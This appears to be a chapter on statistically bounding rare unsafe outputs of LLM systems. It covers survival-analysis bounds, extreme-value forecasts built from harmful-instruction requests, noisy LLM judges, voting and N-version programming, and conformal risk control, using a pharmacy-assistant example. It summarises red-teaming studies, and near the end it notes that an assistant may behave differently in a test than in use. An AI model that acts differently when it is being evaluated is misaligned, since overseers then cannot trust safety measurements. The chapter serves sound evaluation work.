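*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) studies how many replies a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe. If replies are independent and each is unsafe with probability q(x), the first unsafe one takes 1/q(x) attempts on average. The tester often runs out of budget before seeing it, and then knows only that it takes more attempts than were made. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they handle it with *survival analysis*.

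The method predicts a lower bound for each new prompt. With a bound of 1,000, the first 999 replies should all be safe. The researchers aim for bounds that are right for 90% of prompts, and proceed as follows:

1. They sample many replies to one set of prompts and train a program to predict the number of attempts from a prompt's text.
2. For a second set, they decide before sampling how many replies to draw for each prompt, spending more where the predicted number is high and skipping some prompts at random.
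3. They give the remaining prompts extra weight to make up for the ones they skipped, and estimate how often the predictions are too high.
4. They adjust the predictions until about 10% are too high.

The test of the method used 99,442 half-sentences for Llama 3.2 1B to complete, about 30 million replies, and an automatic classifier for toxic text. The adjusted bounds were right for close to 90% of new prompts at every budget. The unadjusted predictions were too cautious, and a simpler way of dividing the budget gave unreliable bounds when the budget was small. Once the program is trained and adjusted, it can predict a bound for a new prompt without running the language model.

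The guarantee holds even if replies to the same prompt influence one another, but the prompts must be drawn independently from the same distribution as future prompts. The guarantee also has a small error allowance, which shrinks as the second set of prompts grows.

The 90% confidence is an average over all prompts, so a bound of 1,000 doesn't establish a low failure rate for any particular prompt. If a model always failed on 10% of prompts and never on the rest, a bound of 1,000 for every prompt would be right 90% of the time, although the overall failure rate was 10%. If the 90% did apply to a particular prompt, and its replies were independent, a bound of 1,000 would mean that q(x) was at most about 1 in 9,500. Davidov and colleagues also warn that the guarantee may not hold for a group of prompts selected because their bounds are high or low. A company can use the bounds to decide which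 prompts need stronger checks, but it can't use bounds that are wrong for one prompt in ten to show that a system meets a limit of 1 in 10,000.

### Extrapolating to queries nobody has tested

A small test may not include the most dangerous queries that a system will receive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst queries in the test to estimate how dangerous those will be. It applies *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict, for example, the highest flood in 100 years from a shorter record.

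The method measures q(x) for each test query and converts it into a score, −ln(−ln q(x)), which rises with q(x). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls almost linearly at high scores. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the fitted line gives a q(x) of 10⁻⁶ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, and because the line is straight, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is therefore about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for the worst query in 10,000 and about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000.

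In the main experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous substances. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have been very far off.

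Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 or 500 replies per request and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. Its forecasts of whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

Extrapolation assumes that the most dangerous queries continue the pattern of the ten worst in the test. Suppose a fault makes a model fail every time it sees a particular string of characters, which occurs in one query in a million. A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss the fault, and the fitted line could not predict it. Angell and colleagues avoid assuming a shape by using the distribution of their test results directly, but they can't predict a probability higher than any they have measured. Jones and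 colleagues also assume that test queries and future queries have the same distribution, and they don't give a margin of error for their forecasts.

### What each method can support

While developing its assistant, the pharmacy could use importance sampling to check whether version 3.2 handles known mistakes better than version 3.1, and it could search logged queries for combinations of medicines that cause trouble. Before accepting version 3.2, the pharmacy would still have to run the test with 78,000 randomly drawn queries, because only that test covers kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

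| Method | Access needed | Type of result | Permissible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | Outputs | Upper bound on p at a stated confidence level | Accept or reject a system |
| Importance sampling with an altered model (Angell and colleagues) | Weights and token probabilities | Unbiased estimate of q(x), which may miss some failures | Compare versions and find risky inputs |
| Cross-entropy search over inputs (Kim and colleagues) | Outputs and a known input distribution | Estimate of p for that distribution | Compare systems and find faults to repair |
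| Search for harmful outputs (Nazeri and colleagues) | Token probabilities and internal activations | Certain lower bound on q(x) | Reject, never accept |
| Search of all likely outputs (*BEAVER*) | Token probabilities | Certain lower and upper bounds on q(x) | Accept or reject single inputs with short replies and a lenient limit |
| Survival analysis (Davidov and colleagues) | Outputs | Number of replies before the first failure, right for about 90% of prompts | Decide which prompts need stronger checks |
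| Extreme value extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities or many outputs per query | Forecast of the highest q(x) among future queries | Plan further tests and monitoring, or delay a release |

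## When the labelling of failures is itself unreliable

The methods described so far assume that every label is correct. In practice the *judge*, the person or program that labels each output, misses some failures and flags some acceptable outputs. Its *detection rate*, s, is the share of failures it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of acceptable outputs it flags. Many testers use a language model as the judge because it costs far less than people do. When failures are rare, even a good automatic judge can make more mistakes than there are failures.

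### Mostly false alarms

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant is exactly at its limit of 1 dangerous draft in 10,000, and an automatic judge has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. The share of drafts that the judge flags is

m = s·p + f·(1 − p) = 0.00009 + 0.0009999 ≈ 0.0011.

This is eleven times the true failure rate, and only about 8% of the flags are correct. In the pharmacy's test of 78,000 drafts, the judge would flag about 85, of which 7 would be dangerous. It would flag about 78 drafts even if the assistant never gave dangerous advice, so a perfect assistant would fail a test that allows three failures. The number of flags varies by about nine from test to test by chance, which is more than the difference of seven between this assistant and a perfect one.

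*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this problem when estimating how often users see posts that break its rules. If 0.1% of views involve a violation and the false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of the flags are false. Pinterest therefore adjusts its judge's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms. It also corrects the measured rate when the false-alarm rate is more than about a tenth of the measured rate. In the pharmacy's case, the fraction is more than nine-tenths.

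### Missed failures

False alarms make a good system look bad, but people can dismiss them by checking every flag. Missed failures still go uncounted, so a bad system can look good. If a fraction s of failures is detected and the true failure rate is p, the chance that n trials produce no confirmed failure is (1 − sp)ⁿ, and the upper bound after a clean test is about 3/(sn) instead of 3/n. The pharmacy needs 29,956 clean drafts if every failure is detected, 33,285 if 90% are, and about 60,000 if 50% are. Vets face the same problem when showing that a herd is free of a disease, and *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists methods for tests that miss some infected animals but raise no false alarms.

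Pharmacists also miss some dangerous drafts. If they detected 95% of them, finding three in 78,000 would give an upper bound of 1.05 in 10,000, just above the limit. The company would need about 81,700 drafts to bring the bound down to the limit.

The detection rate is itself uncertain, because a tester has to estimate it from known failures. As with the two-part claim earlier, a lower bound on s and a clean test, each with 97.5% confidence, together give at least 95%. If the judge detects nine-tenths of the known failures, the pharmacy needs:

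| Known failures | Detected | Lower bound on s | Clean drafts for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 56% | 66,500 |
| 20 | 18 | 68% | 54,000 |
| 100 | 90 | 82% | 44,800 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% | 41,900 |

Known failures are scarce. If dangerous drafts occurred at the pharmacy's limit, a random sample would need about a million drafts to include 100 dangerous ones, and pharmacists would have to read the whole sample. The company has only two dangerous drafts from earlier versions. If the judge flagged both, the lower bound on its detection rate would be just 16%.

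### Correcting the observed rate

A tester who knows s and f can work backwards from the share of flagged outputs to the true failure rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Rearranging m = sp + f(1 − p) gives m − f = (s − f)p, and therefore

p = (m − f)/(s − f).

For the pharmacy, this is (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 1 in 10,000 as expected. But the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in f changes the estimate a lot. If the tester believed f was 0.0009, the estimate would rise to 2.1 in 10,000. If the tester believed it was 0.0011, the estimate would be below zero. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, which concerns a tapeworm disease, warns that health officials who overestimate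 the false-alarm rate in this way will dismiss real infections as false alarms and may wrongly declare a region free of disease.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how uncertainty about the judge widens the final interval. If the judge labels n outputs, and people have also labelled a *calibration set* with n₁ failures and n₀ acceptable outputs, the variance of the corrected estimate is about

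[m(1 − m)/n + p²·s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)².

With 78,000 test drafts and a calibration set of 100 dangerous and 10,000 harmless drafts, the standard error is nearly 4 in 10,000, almost four times the failure rate that the pharmacy wants to measure. The false-alarm term accounts for about 88% of the variance, so the standard error would hardly fall even if the judge labelled an unlimited number of test drafts.

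Lee and colleagues also give a formula for when using a judge is better than measuring the failure rate directly with the same number of human labels. By this formula, a judge that detects 90% of failures would need a false-alarm rate below about 7 in 100,000 to be worth using at the pharmacy's limit. None of the seven judges they tested met the formula's condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, though one did on an easier benchmark.

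The correction can also fail if a tester reuses old calibration data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured s − f for the same judge on two models' answers to biology questions and found 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. Using one model's calibration for both could make the worse model look better, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. A pharmacy that replaces its assistant's language model should therefore check its judge again.

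In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the correction into an acceptance test by converting the limit p₀ into a limit on the flag rate, f + (s − f)p₀, and lowering it by a margin for uncertainty in the test results and both of the judge's rates. Their main illustration uses a failure limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Even there, the test is much less likely to accept a good system than it would be if the tester knew the judge's rates exactly. At the pharmacy's limit, with f estimated from 10,000 harmless drafts, an assistant that never failed would pass only about one time in twenty, even if the judge labelled a million drafts.

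### Constrained maximum likelihood

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to get more from a small number of human labels by combining a small set of outputs labelled by both people and the judge, a much larger set labelled only by the judge, and limits on how good or bad the judge can be.

Each output in the small set is a detected failure with probability ps, a missed failure with probability p(1 − s), a false alarm with probability (1 − p)f, or a correctly accepted output with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). In the large set, the judge flags each output with probability ps + (1 − p)f. The method multiplies the probabilities of all the observed results and looks for the values of p, s and f that maximize the product, keeping s and f within their limits.

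The first version, *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, took these limits from existing knowledge about the judge. The later version calculates them from the small human-labelled set, as ranges that contain each rate with 75% probability under a flat prior. The limits are then no longer independent of that set, and the theoretical analysis does not cover using the same data twice.

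The method assumes that both sets are independent samples from the same system and that the judge's decisions are independent. The basic form also assumes that s and f are the same for all outputs. A second form groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates the rates separately for each group.

The researchers estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe replies, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, and, in another experiment, the error rate of a small model that classified comments as toxic or not. The basic method reduced the mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth, by up to about 9% compared with other methods that do not sort outputs into groups. A 9% reduction has roughly the same effect as collecting 10% more human labels. The second form reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best competing method, mostly when human labels were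 scarce.

These gains would not solve the pharmacy's problem. They came from simulations with failure rates between 40% and 60%, far above the rate the pharmacy allows. The researchers show that wrong limits cause an error that more data cannot remove, and that the limits on f matter most when failures are rare. If a calibration set contained 10 false alarms in 10,000 harmless drafts, the permitted range for f would run from about 7 to 15 in 10,000. The width of that range is several times the pharmacy's maximum failure rate. The method also only estimates p, whereas an acceptance test needs an upper bound on it.

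### A guarantee for the judge

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the judge's own error rate. Developers often adapt a general safety judge to their own rules by training it on labelled examples. The judge's error rate on those examples usually underestimates its error rate on new ones, because the training may have fitted the examples' peculiarities. PAC-Bayes theory corrects for this by adding a penalty that grows with the complexity of the adaptation. Lamb and colleagues measure complexity by the number of bits needed to store the change to the judge, and in one case they cut it from 576 bits to 80. So few bits can't encode many examples, so the penalty is modest even with only 792 examples.

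For the judge Llama Guard 3 1B, the method gave upper bounds of 23% to 39% on the share of wrong labels in four datasets, where the measured error rates were 16% to 29%. Developers who can spare some examples for a separate test may do as well without the method. On the two smallest datasets, setting aside about 10% of the examples was enough for an ordinary bound to be tighter than the method's.

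The guarantee holds only while the system stays fixed, including its model, sampling settings, standing instructions and distribution of prompts. If the pharmacy changed any of these, it would have to label new drafts and recalculate the bound.

A judge's overall error rate is also the wrong measure when failures are rare. A judge that never flagged anything would be wrong on only 1 in 10,000 of the pharmacy's drafts, but it would detect none of the dangerous ones. To bound the share of failures the judge misses, Lamb and colleagues' method would need a sample made up entirely of dangerous drafts, which the pharmacy doesn't have.

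### Judges that vary and judges that share mistakes

A language model used as a judge may also sample its outputs, so it can flag a draft on one run and accept it on the next. Feng and colleagues allow for this by treating each label as random. The formulas above still hold, with s and f as averages over the judge's runs, provided the judge's settings and the number of runs per output are the same in calibration and in the test.

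Running the judge twice and flagging a draft if either run flags it may help. If each run has an independent 90% chance of detecting each failure, two runs detect 99% of failures. If the judge always detects the same 90% and misses the rest, the second run adds nothing. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used language models to label British police records, and needed repeated runs, human review and a statistical correction to get trustworthy overall rates. It still advises against using the labels to pick out individual cases, even when the labels combine many runs.

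A judge may also share blind spots with the system it judges, especially if both use the same underlying model. Suppose 70% of the assistant's dangerous drafts come from errors about medicines that the judge shares. If the judge detects 10% of these drafts and 95% of the others, its overall detection rate is only about 36%. Testing the judge on mistakes that pharmacists invented would not reveal this. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* warns more generally that evaluators trained on data can introduce dependencies that invalidate a statistical certificate, so that a system appears safe when it isn't.

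### Reviewing flagged and unflagged outputs

People can remove most false alarms by reviewing every flag. To find out what the judge missed, they can review a random sample of the outputs that it did not flag. If they find no failures in u of these outputs, the rate of missed failures is at most about 3.69/u with 97.5% confidence:

| Upper bound on missed failures | Unflagged outputs to review | Time at one minute each |
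|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 368 | 6 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,688 | 61 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36,887 | 615 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 368,887 | 6,148 hours |

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes a case in which a language model labelled conversations between programmers and a second program flagged labels that were probably wrong. Reviewers then read 5,000 unflagged conversations. Of the 4,800 that the model had labelled non-toxic, four were toxic (0.083%, with a 95% interval of 0.023% to 0.213%). The paper calls this the false-negative rate, but that term usually means the share of toxic conversations that the model missed, which could be far higher if toxic conversations were rare.

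For the pharmacy, reviewing unflagged drafts saves nothing. It would have to read 36,887 of them to support its limit, while the zero-failure test without an automatic judge needs only 29,956 drafts. The judge saves work only if the company can establish its detection rate in another way, such as with planted failures:

1. Pharmacists make 200 safe drafts dangerous, for example by changing a dose or deleting a warning. If the judge flags 180, its detection rate for such drafts is at least about 85%, with 97.5% confidence.
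2. The company runs the assistant on 138,000 logged queries, and the judge labels every draft.
3. Pharmacists read every flagged draft, about 140 in all. The assistant passes if at most five are dangerous.
4. Pharmacists also read 3,688 random unflagged drafts. If any is dangerous, the company stops relying on the judge.

An assistant with a failure rate of 2 in 100,000 would pass step 3 about 96% of the time. Pharmacists would spend about 67 hours reading, plus the time to write the planted drafts, compared with 1,300 hours for the original plan.

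These mistakes, like the drafts planted among the staff's work, may be easier to spot than the assistant's own. If the judge detected only 40% of the assistant's real mistakes, five confirmed failures would support a limit of only about 2 in 10,000. If the assistant failed at that rate, the sample in step 4 would contain no dangerous drafts about two times in three, so the company would probably not notice. The company can use this cheaper test to screen new versions during development. For the acceptance test, its pharmacists should still read every draft, at least until the company has collected enough real mistakes to measure the judge's detection rate on them.

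## Voting over several samples

A developer can run a system several times on one input and return the most common answer. Like running a judge twice, this removes occasional failures but not those that happen every time, so the benefit depends on how q(x) varies across inputs.

### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose every answer is simply right or wrong, and the majority of k runs decides, where k is odd to avoid ties. If the runs on an input are independent and each fails with probability q, the majority is wrong with probability

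M_k(q) = Σ C(k, j) qʲ (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j = (k + 1)/2, …, k.

If each sample fails independently with probability q, the majority of three votes is wrong with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³. A system that fails 10% of the time on every input gives a wrong majority 2.8% of the time with three votes and 0.86% of the time with five.

Other systems with the same average get no such benefit:

| System | One run | Three votes | Five votes | Very many votes |
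|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 10% of the time on every input | 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | close to 0% |
| Always fails on a tenth of inputs, never on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fails 60% of the time on a sixth of inputs, never on the rest | 10% | 10.8% | 11.4% | 16.7% |

In the last row, voting over three samples raises the failure probability on the difficult inputs from 60% to 64.8%, because the model usually gets these inputs wrong and voting makes the usual result more likely.

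Voting lowers the failure rate on inputs where q(x) is below one half and raises it where q(x) is between one half and one. As the number of votes grows, the overall failure rate approaches the share of inputs where q(x) is above one half. If q(x) averages 10%, three votes can leave a failure rate anywhere from 2.8% to 11.25%. The highest rate occurs when q(x) is 75% on every input that can fail.

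The shop assistant from the first section fails on 2.07% of questions with one run and on 1.1% with three votes. Voting almost eliminates its occasional mistakes about orders and returns. The voucher question, where q(x) falls only from 30% to 21.6%, accounts for 97% of the remaining failures.

### When many answers are possible

If there are several possible wrong answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. With enough votes, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common, even though q(x) is 60%. Three votes are too few, since at least two are right 35% of the time, two or more agree on a wrong answer 17% of the time, and all three differ 48% of the time.

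Right answers can also split the vote. If a model gives a right answer 60% of the time, but divides it evenly between two wordings that the program counts as different, each wording gets 30% and a single wrong answer with 40% wins. The pharmacy would have this problem with every query, because two drafts hardly ever have the same wording. It could compare one detail, such as the recommended dose, but three drafts might agree on the dose and all leave out the same warning.

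### Self-consistency

Short answers, such as numbers, are much easier to compare. In *self-consistency*, a method from 2023, a program samples several step-by-step solutions to a problem and returns the most common final answer. Joshi and colleagues cite its large gains on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a case where random sampling improves accuracy. The method suits arithmetic because different mistakes tend to produce different wrong numbers.

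More recent results show the gains can be modest. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write programs for 224 competition problems. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of five programming languages and three styles of instruction. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem, and let groups of three or five programs vote on each output.

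With three votes, groups of programs from the same model achieved only 27% of the gain calculated for programs whose failures fall at random across the tests. With five votes, they achieved 24%. If many of the failures were systematic, one would expect the extra votes not to raise this share.

### N-version programming

Software engineers tried voting long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, which dates from the 1970s, several people or teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another, and the system uses the majority output. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three programs each fail once in a million runs, and do so independently, a majority fails only about three times in a trillion. On that assumption, cheap programs could make an extremely reliable system, and one proposal was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists.

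The best-known test of this hope is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checked fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fitted inside a circle, and produced 241 yes/no results.

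The students received fifteen worked examples and were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results for that input was wrong.

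Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced coincident failures on about 126 inputs, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not once the computer rounds the results. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake and another failed 37 times, always when the first did too. Programmers at both universities made the shared mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

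### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the students had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the program was too small to allow much diversity, and that experiments at UCLA had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA researchers had never tested for independence. The UCLA programs with published failure rates were also much less reliable than Knight and Leveson's. In one UCLA experiment, single programs failed on 27% of inputs and groups of three failed on 20%, although the inputs may have been unusually difficult.

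The strongest part of the reply is a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. The experiment used methods close to those the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. Its results also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their own result might not apply to other programs. They thought professional programmers would probably give somewhat different results from students, but saw no obvious reason to expect fewer shared failures. The critics had no measurements showing that better methods would make failures independent.

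Voting can still be useful despite the results of these two experiments. In Knight and Leveson's data, a randomly chosen group of three programs would give a wrong majority on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 failures in a million for a single program. If failures were independent, the figure for three programs would be about one in a million. Voting therefore reduced the failure rate by a factor of 19, while independence would have predicted a factor of more than 600. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood recommend diverse programs for building reliable systems, but warn that two programs with failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 do not justify a claim of 1 in a million for the system.

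### Why independent programmers fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, published a year before the experiment appeared in full, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why programs written independently do not fail independently. They consider everyone who might write the program, and let q(x) be the share of these people whose program fails on input x. They then choose two of these people at random.

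1. On input x, both programs fail with probability q(x)², because the choice of one programmer does not affect the choice of the other.
2. Over all inputs, both fail with probability E[q²].
3. If the failures were independent, this probability would be (E[q])².
4. The difference, E[q²] − (E[q])², equals E[(q − E[q])²], because both expressions are the variance of q(x). An average of squares can't be negative.

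E[q²] is therefore at least (E[q])², and the two are equal only if every input is equally difficult. If runs failed independently, two runs would both fail on 1% of inputs for each of the three systems in the first table. The true figures are 1%, 10% and 6%. The variance in step 4 is the between-input variance, which also makes repeated runs less informative than new inputs.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Eckhardt and Lee calculate the majority's failure probability on each input with the formula M_k(q) and average it over the operational profile. Failures can be strongly correlated. In Knight and Leveson's counts, a second program had a 1.8% chance of failing on an input where one randomly chosen program had failed, compared with 0.07% on an average input.

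### Samples from one model

This derivation fits a language model even better than it fits programmers, because the population of programmers is imaginary, while a tester can draw as many answers as needed from a model's output distribution. If the runs share no memory or stored answers, they are independent for a fixed input x, and q(x) is the per-input failure probability used throughout.

The analogy fails because programs written by different people differ more than samples from one model do. No input caused more than eight of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs to fail, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right in all one million tests. Samples from one model all depend on the same training. If the model has learned a wrong fact about a medicine, q(x) may be close to 1 for every question that depends on that fact, and a vote over even a thousand samples would then repeat the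 error.

### Different models, similar mistakes

A developer can try to avoid this by letting different models vote. If two models have failure probabilities q₁(x) and q₂(x), with averages p₁ and p₂, both fail with probability

E[q₁q₂] = p₁p₂ + Cov(q₁, q₂).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both models. It could be negative if each model did well where the other did badly, and the pair would then do better than if the two models failed independently.

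In practice, failures are usually positively correlated, at least for code. Nogueira and colleagues compared pairs of programs that each failed at least one test. An average of 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than by chance on ordinary inputs, and 71.8% did on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allows. These figures include pairs from the same model, which shared more failures than pairs from different models.

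Groups from different models achieved 44% of the ideal gain from voting, compared with 27% or less for groups from one model. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% with three votes and 69% with five. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the instructions hardly helped. Overall, the share of problems solved without any error rose from 88% for one program to 91% with five votes. The most reliable pair of models solved 97%, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%, so a developer should compare any voting system with its best member.

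Some of this overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, which the calculation of chance overlap ignored. But the researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs and found the same few errors behind many different patterns of failure. Their twelve models did not include the largest commercial ones, whose failures might overlap either more or less.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program from the original specification. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million new inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed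 independently.

The other 21 programs form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of these 121 pairs involved different agent systems. The main cause was a single geometry error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

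Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for N-version programming with agents. However, most of the improvement in the average comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, which is not much worse than the groups of three.

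### Refusing to answer when votes disagree

Disagreement is a useful warning sign, and a system can respond to it by giving no answer. Suppose the systems in the first table answer only if three runs all agree, and every failing run on an input gives the same wrong answer:

| System | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 10% of the time on every input | 72.9% | 0.1% | 27.0% |
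| Always fails on a tenth of inputs | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Fails 60% of the time on a sixth of inputs | 84.4% | 3.6% | 12.0% |

This rule helps the system in the last row, which majority voting made worse. It does not help the system that always fails on the same inputs, because its wrong answers are unanimous.

Researchers in the 1980s also disputed whether silence counts as a failure. One critic held that an N-version system fails only if a majority gives the same wrong output. Knight and Leveson replied that, by this definition, a program that stopped on every run would be perfectly reliable. Whether silence is a failure depends on what happens after the system stops. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its wing flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if they disagreed, because the aircraft could still land safely. A Swedish railway system responded to disagreement by turning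 its signals red. The pharmacy could pass the query to a pharmacist, but an autopilot with no backup can't just stop.

### Conformal risk control

Requiring three votes out of three is an arbitrary rule. *Conformal risk control* chooses the rule from labelled examples so that the failure rate among the answers given stays below a target. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes a version that works as follows:

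1. Give each answer in a labelled sample a score for how reliable it seems, such as the share of ten runs that agree with it.
2. Start with a very strict threshold and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate among answers that reach it.
3. If the bound is within the target, lower the threshold slightly and repeat. Stop at the first threshold that does not pass.
4. In use, give only answers that reach the last threshold that passed.

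The failure rate among answers given is within the target with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted chance of error. Trying many thresholds does not increase the chance of error, because the procedure can go wrong only if the first unsafe threshold it reaches passes by luck. The guarantee requires that new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. It also covers only the average over all answers given, so the system may fail much more often on some kinds of question.

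The simplest bound adds √(ln(2/δ)/2n) to the observed failure rate, where n is the number of answers that reach the threshold. With δ = 10% and no failures, meeting a target of 10% takes 150 answers, but meeting the pharmacy's limit of 1 in 10,000 would take 150 million. Kotte's best version uses the betting game described earlier, with bets of at most half the maximum size, and would need at least 46,000 answers to meet the pharmacy's limit.

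No choice of threshold can rescue a system that fails too often. Suppose it fails on a share μ of inputs and the target is α. Even if it withheld only wrong answers, it would have to withhold at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all answers. One model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24% when extracting names from news text. To reach a target of 10%, it would have to decline at least 15.6% of the texts. On a set of factual questions where models were wrong 80% of the time on average, the minimum was 78%.

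Kotte tested six models with downloadable weights on eight datasets, using several scores and targets between 5% and 20%. The simplest bound certified 51 of the 716 combinations, and the betting method certified 80. Most of the others failed because the models made too many errors for the target.

Kotte then chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's failure rate was above the target. The system's failure rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A variant that adjusts the threshold after each answer did no better at any of seven settings, although it worked well when the data changed gradually. A monitor that received the correct result for every input rightly certified none of the 16 cases. A company could run such a monitor only if it kept labelling answers after release.

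### Testing a voting system

A tester should treat a voting system as one unit. Each trial consists of one input, all the runs on it, the vote and any decision not to answer, and the tester labels only the final result. If the pharmacy's assistant voted over three drafts per query, the acceptance test would still need 78,000 queries, with one result each for pharmacists to label. The assistant would write 234,000 drafts, which would add computing time but not increase the pharmacists' work.

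It isn't safe to calculate the failure rate of a vote from the failure rate of single runs. For a single-run rate of 2%, the formula for three votes gives 0.12%, but that is correct only if every input is equally difficult. The true figure could be as high as 2.25%, or 19 times as much. Agreement between runs can't replace labels either, because runs can agree on a wrong answer, and voting doesn't correct those failures. Knight and Leveson describe engineers who wanted to test two programs against each other and assume that both were right whenever they agreed, which would miss the same failures.

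If a developer has used a set of queries to choose the number of votes, the models or the threshold for answering, the system is fitted to those queries, and the acceptance test needs newly drawn ones.

If the system can decline to answer, the claim has to specify whether its error limit applies to all queries or only to those the system answers. For a limit of 1% of answers, a zero-failure test needs 299 answered queries, so a system that declines 27% of the time would need about 410 queries in total. The claim should also limit how often the system may decline, because a system that declined every query would never give a wrong answer.

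## Adversaries, correlated inputs and tests that do not resemble use

Every failure-rate bound so far assumes that the tester draws trials independently from the distribution of inputs the system receives in use. The pharmacy comes close to this by drawing real queries at random from its logs. The assumption does not hold if someone hunts for queries that make the assistant fail, if thousands of customers send the same question, or if the assistant behaves differently in a test. Running more trials does not help, because it only makes the estimate for the wrong distribution more precise.

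### When an attacker chooses the input

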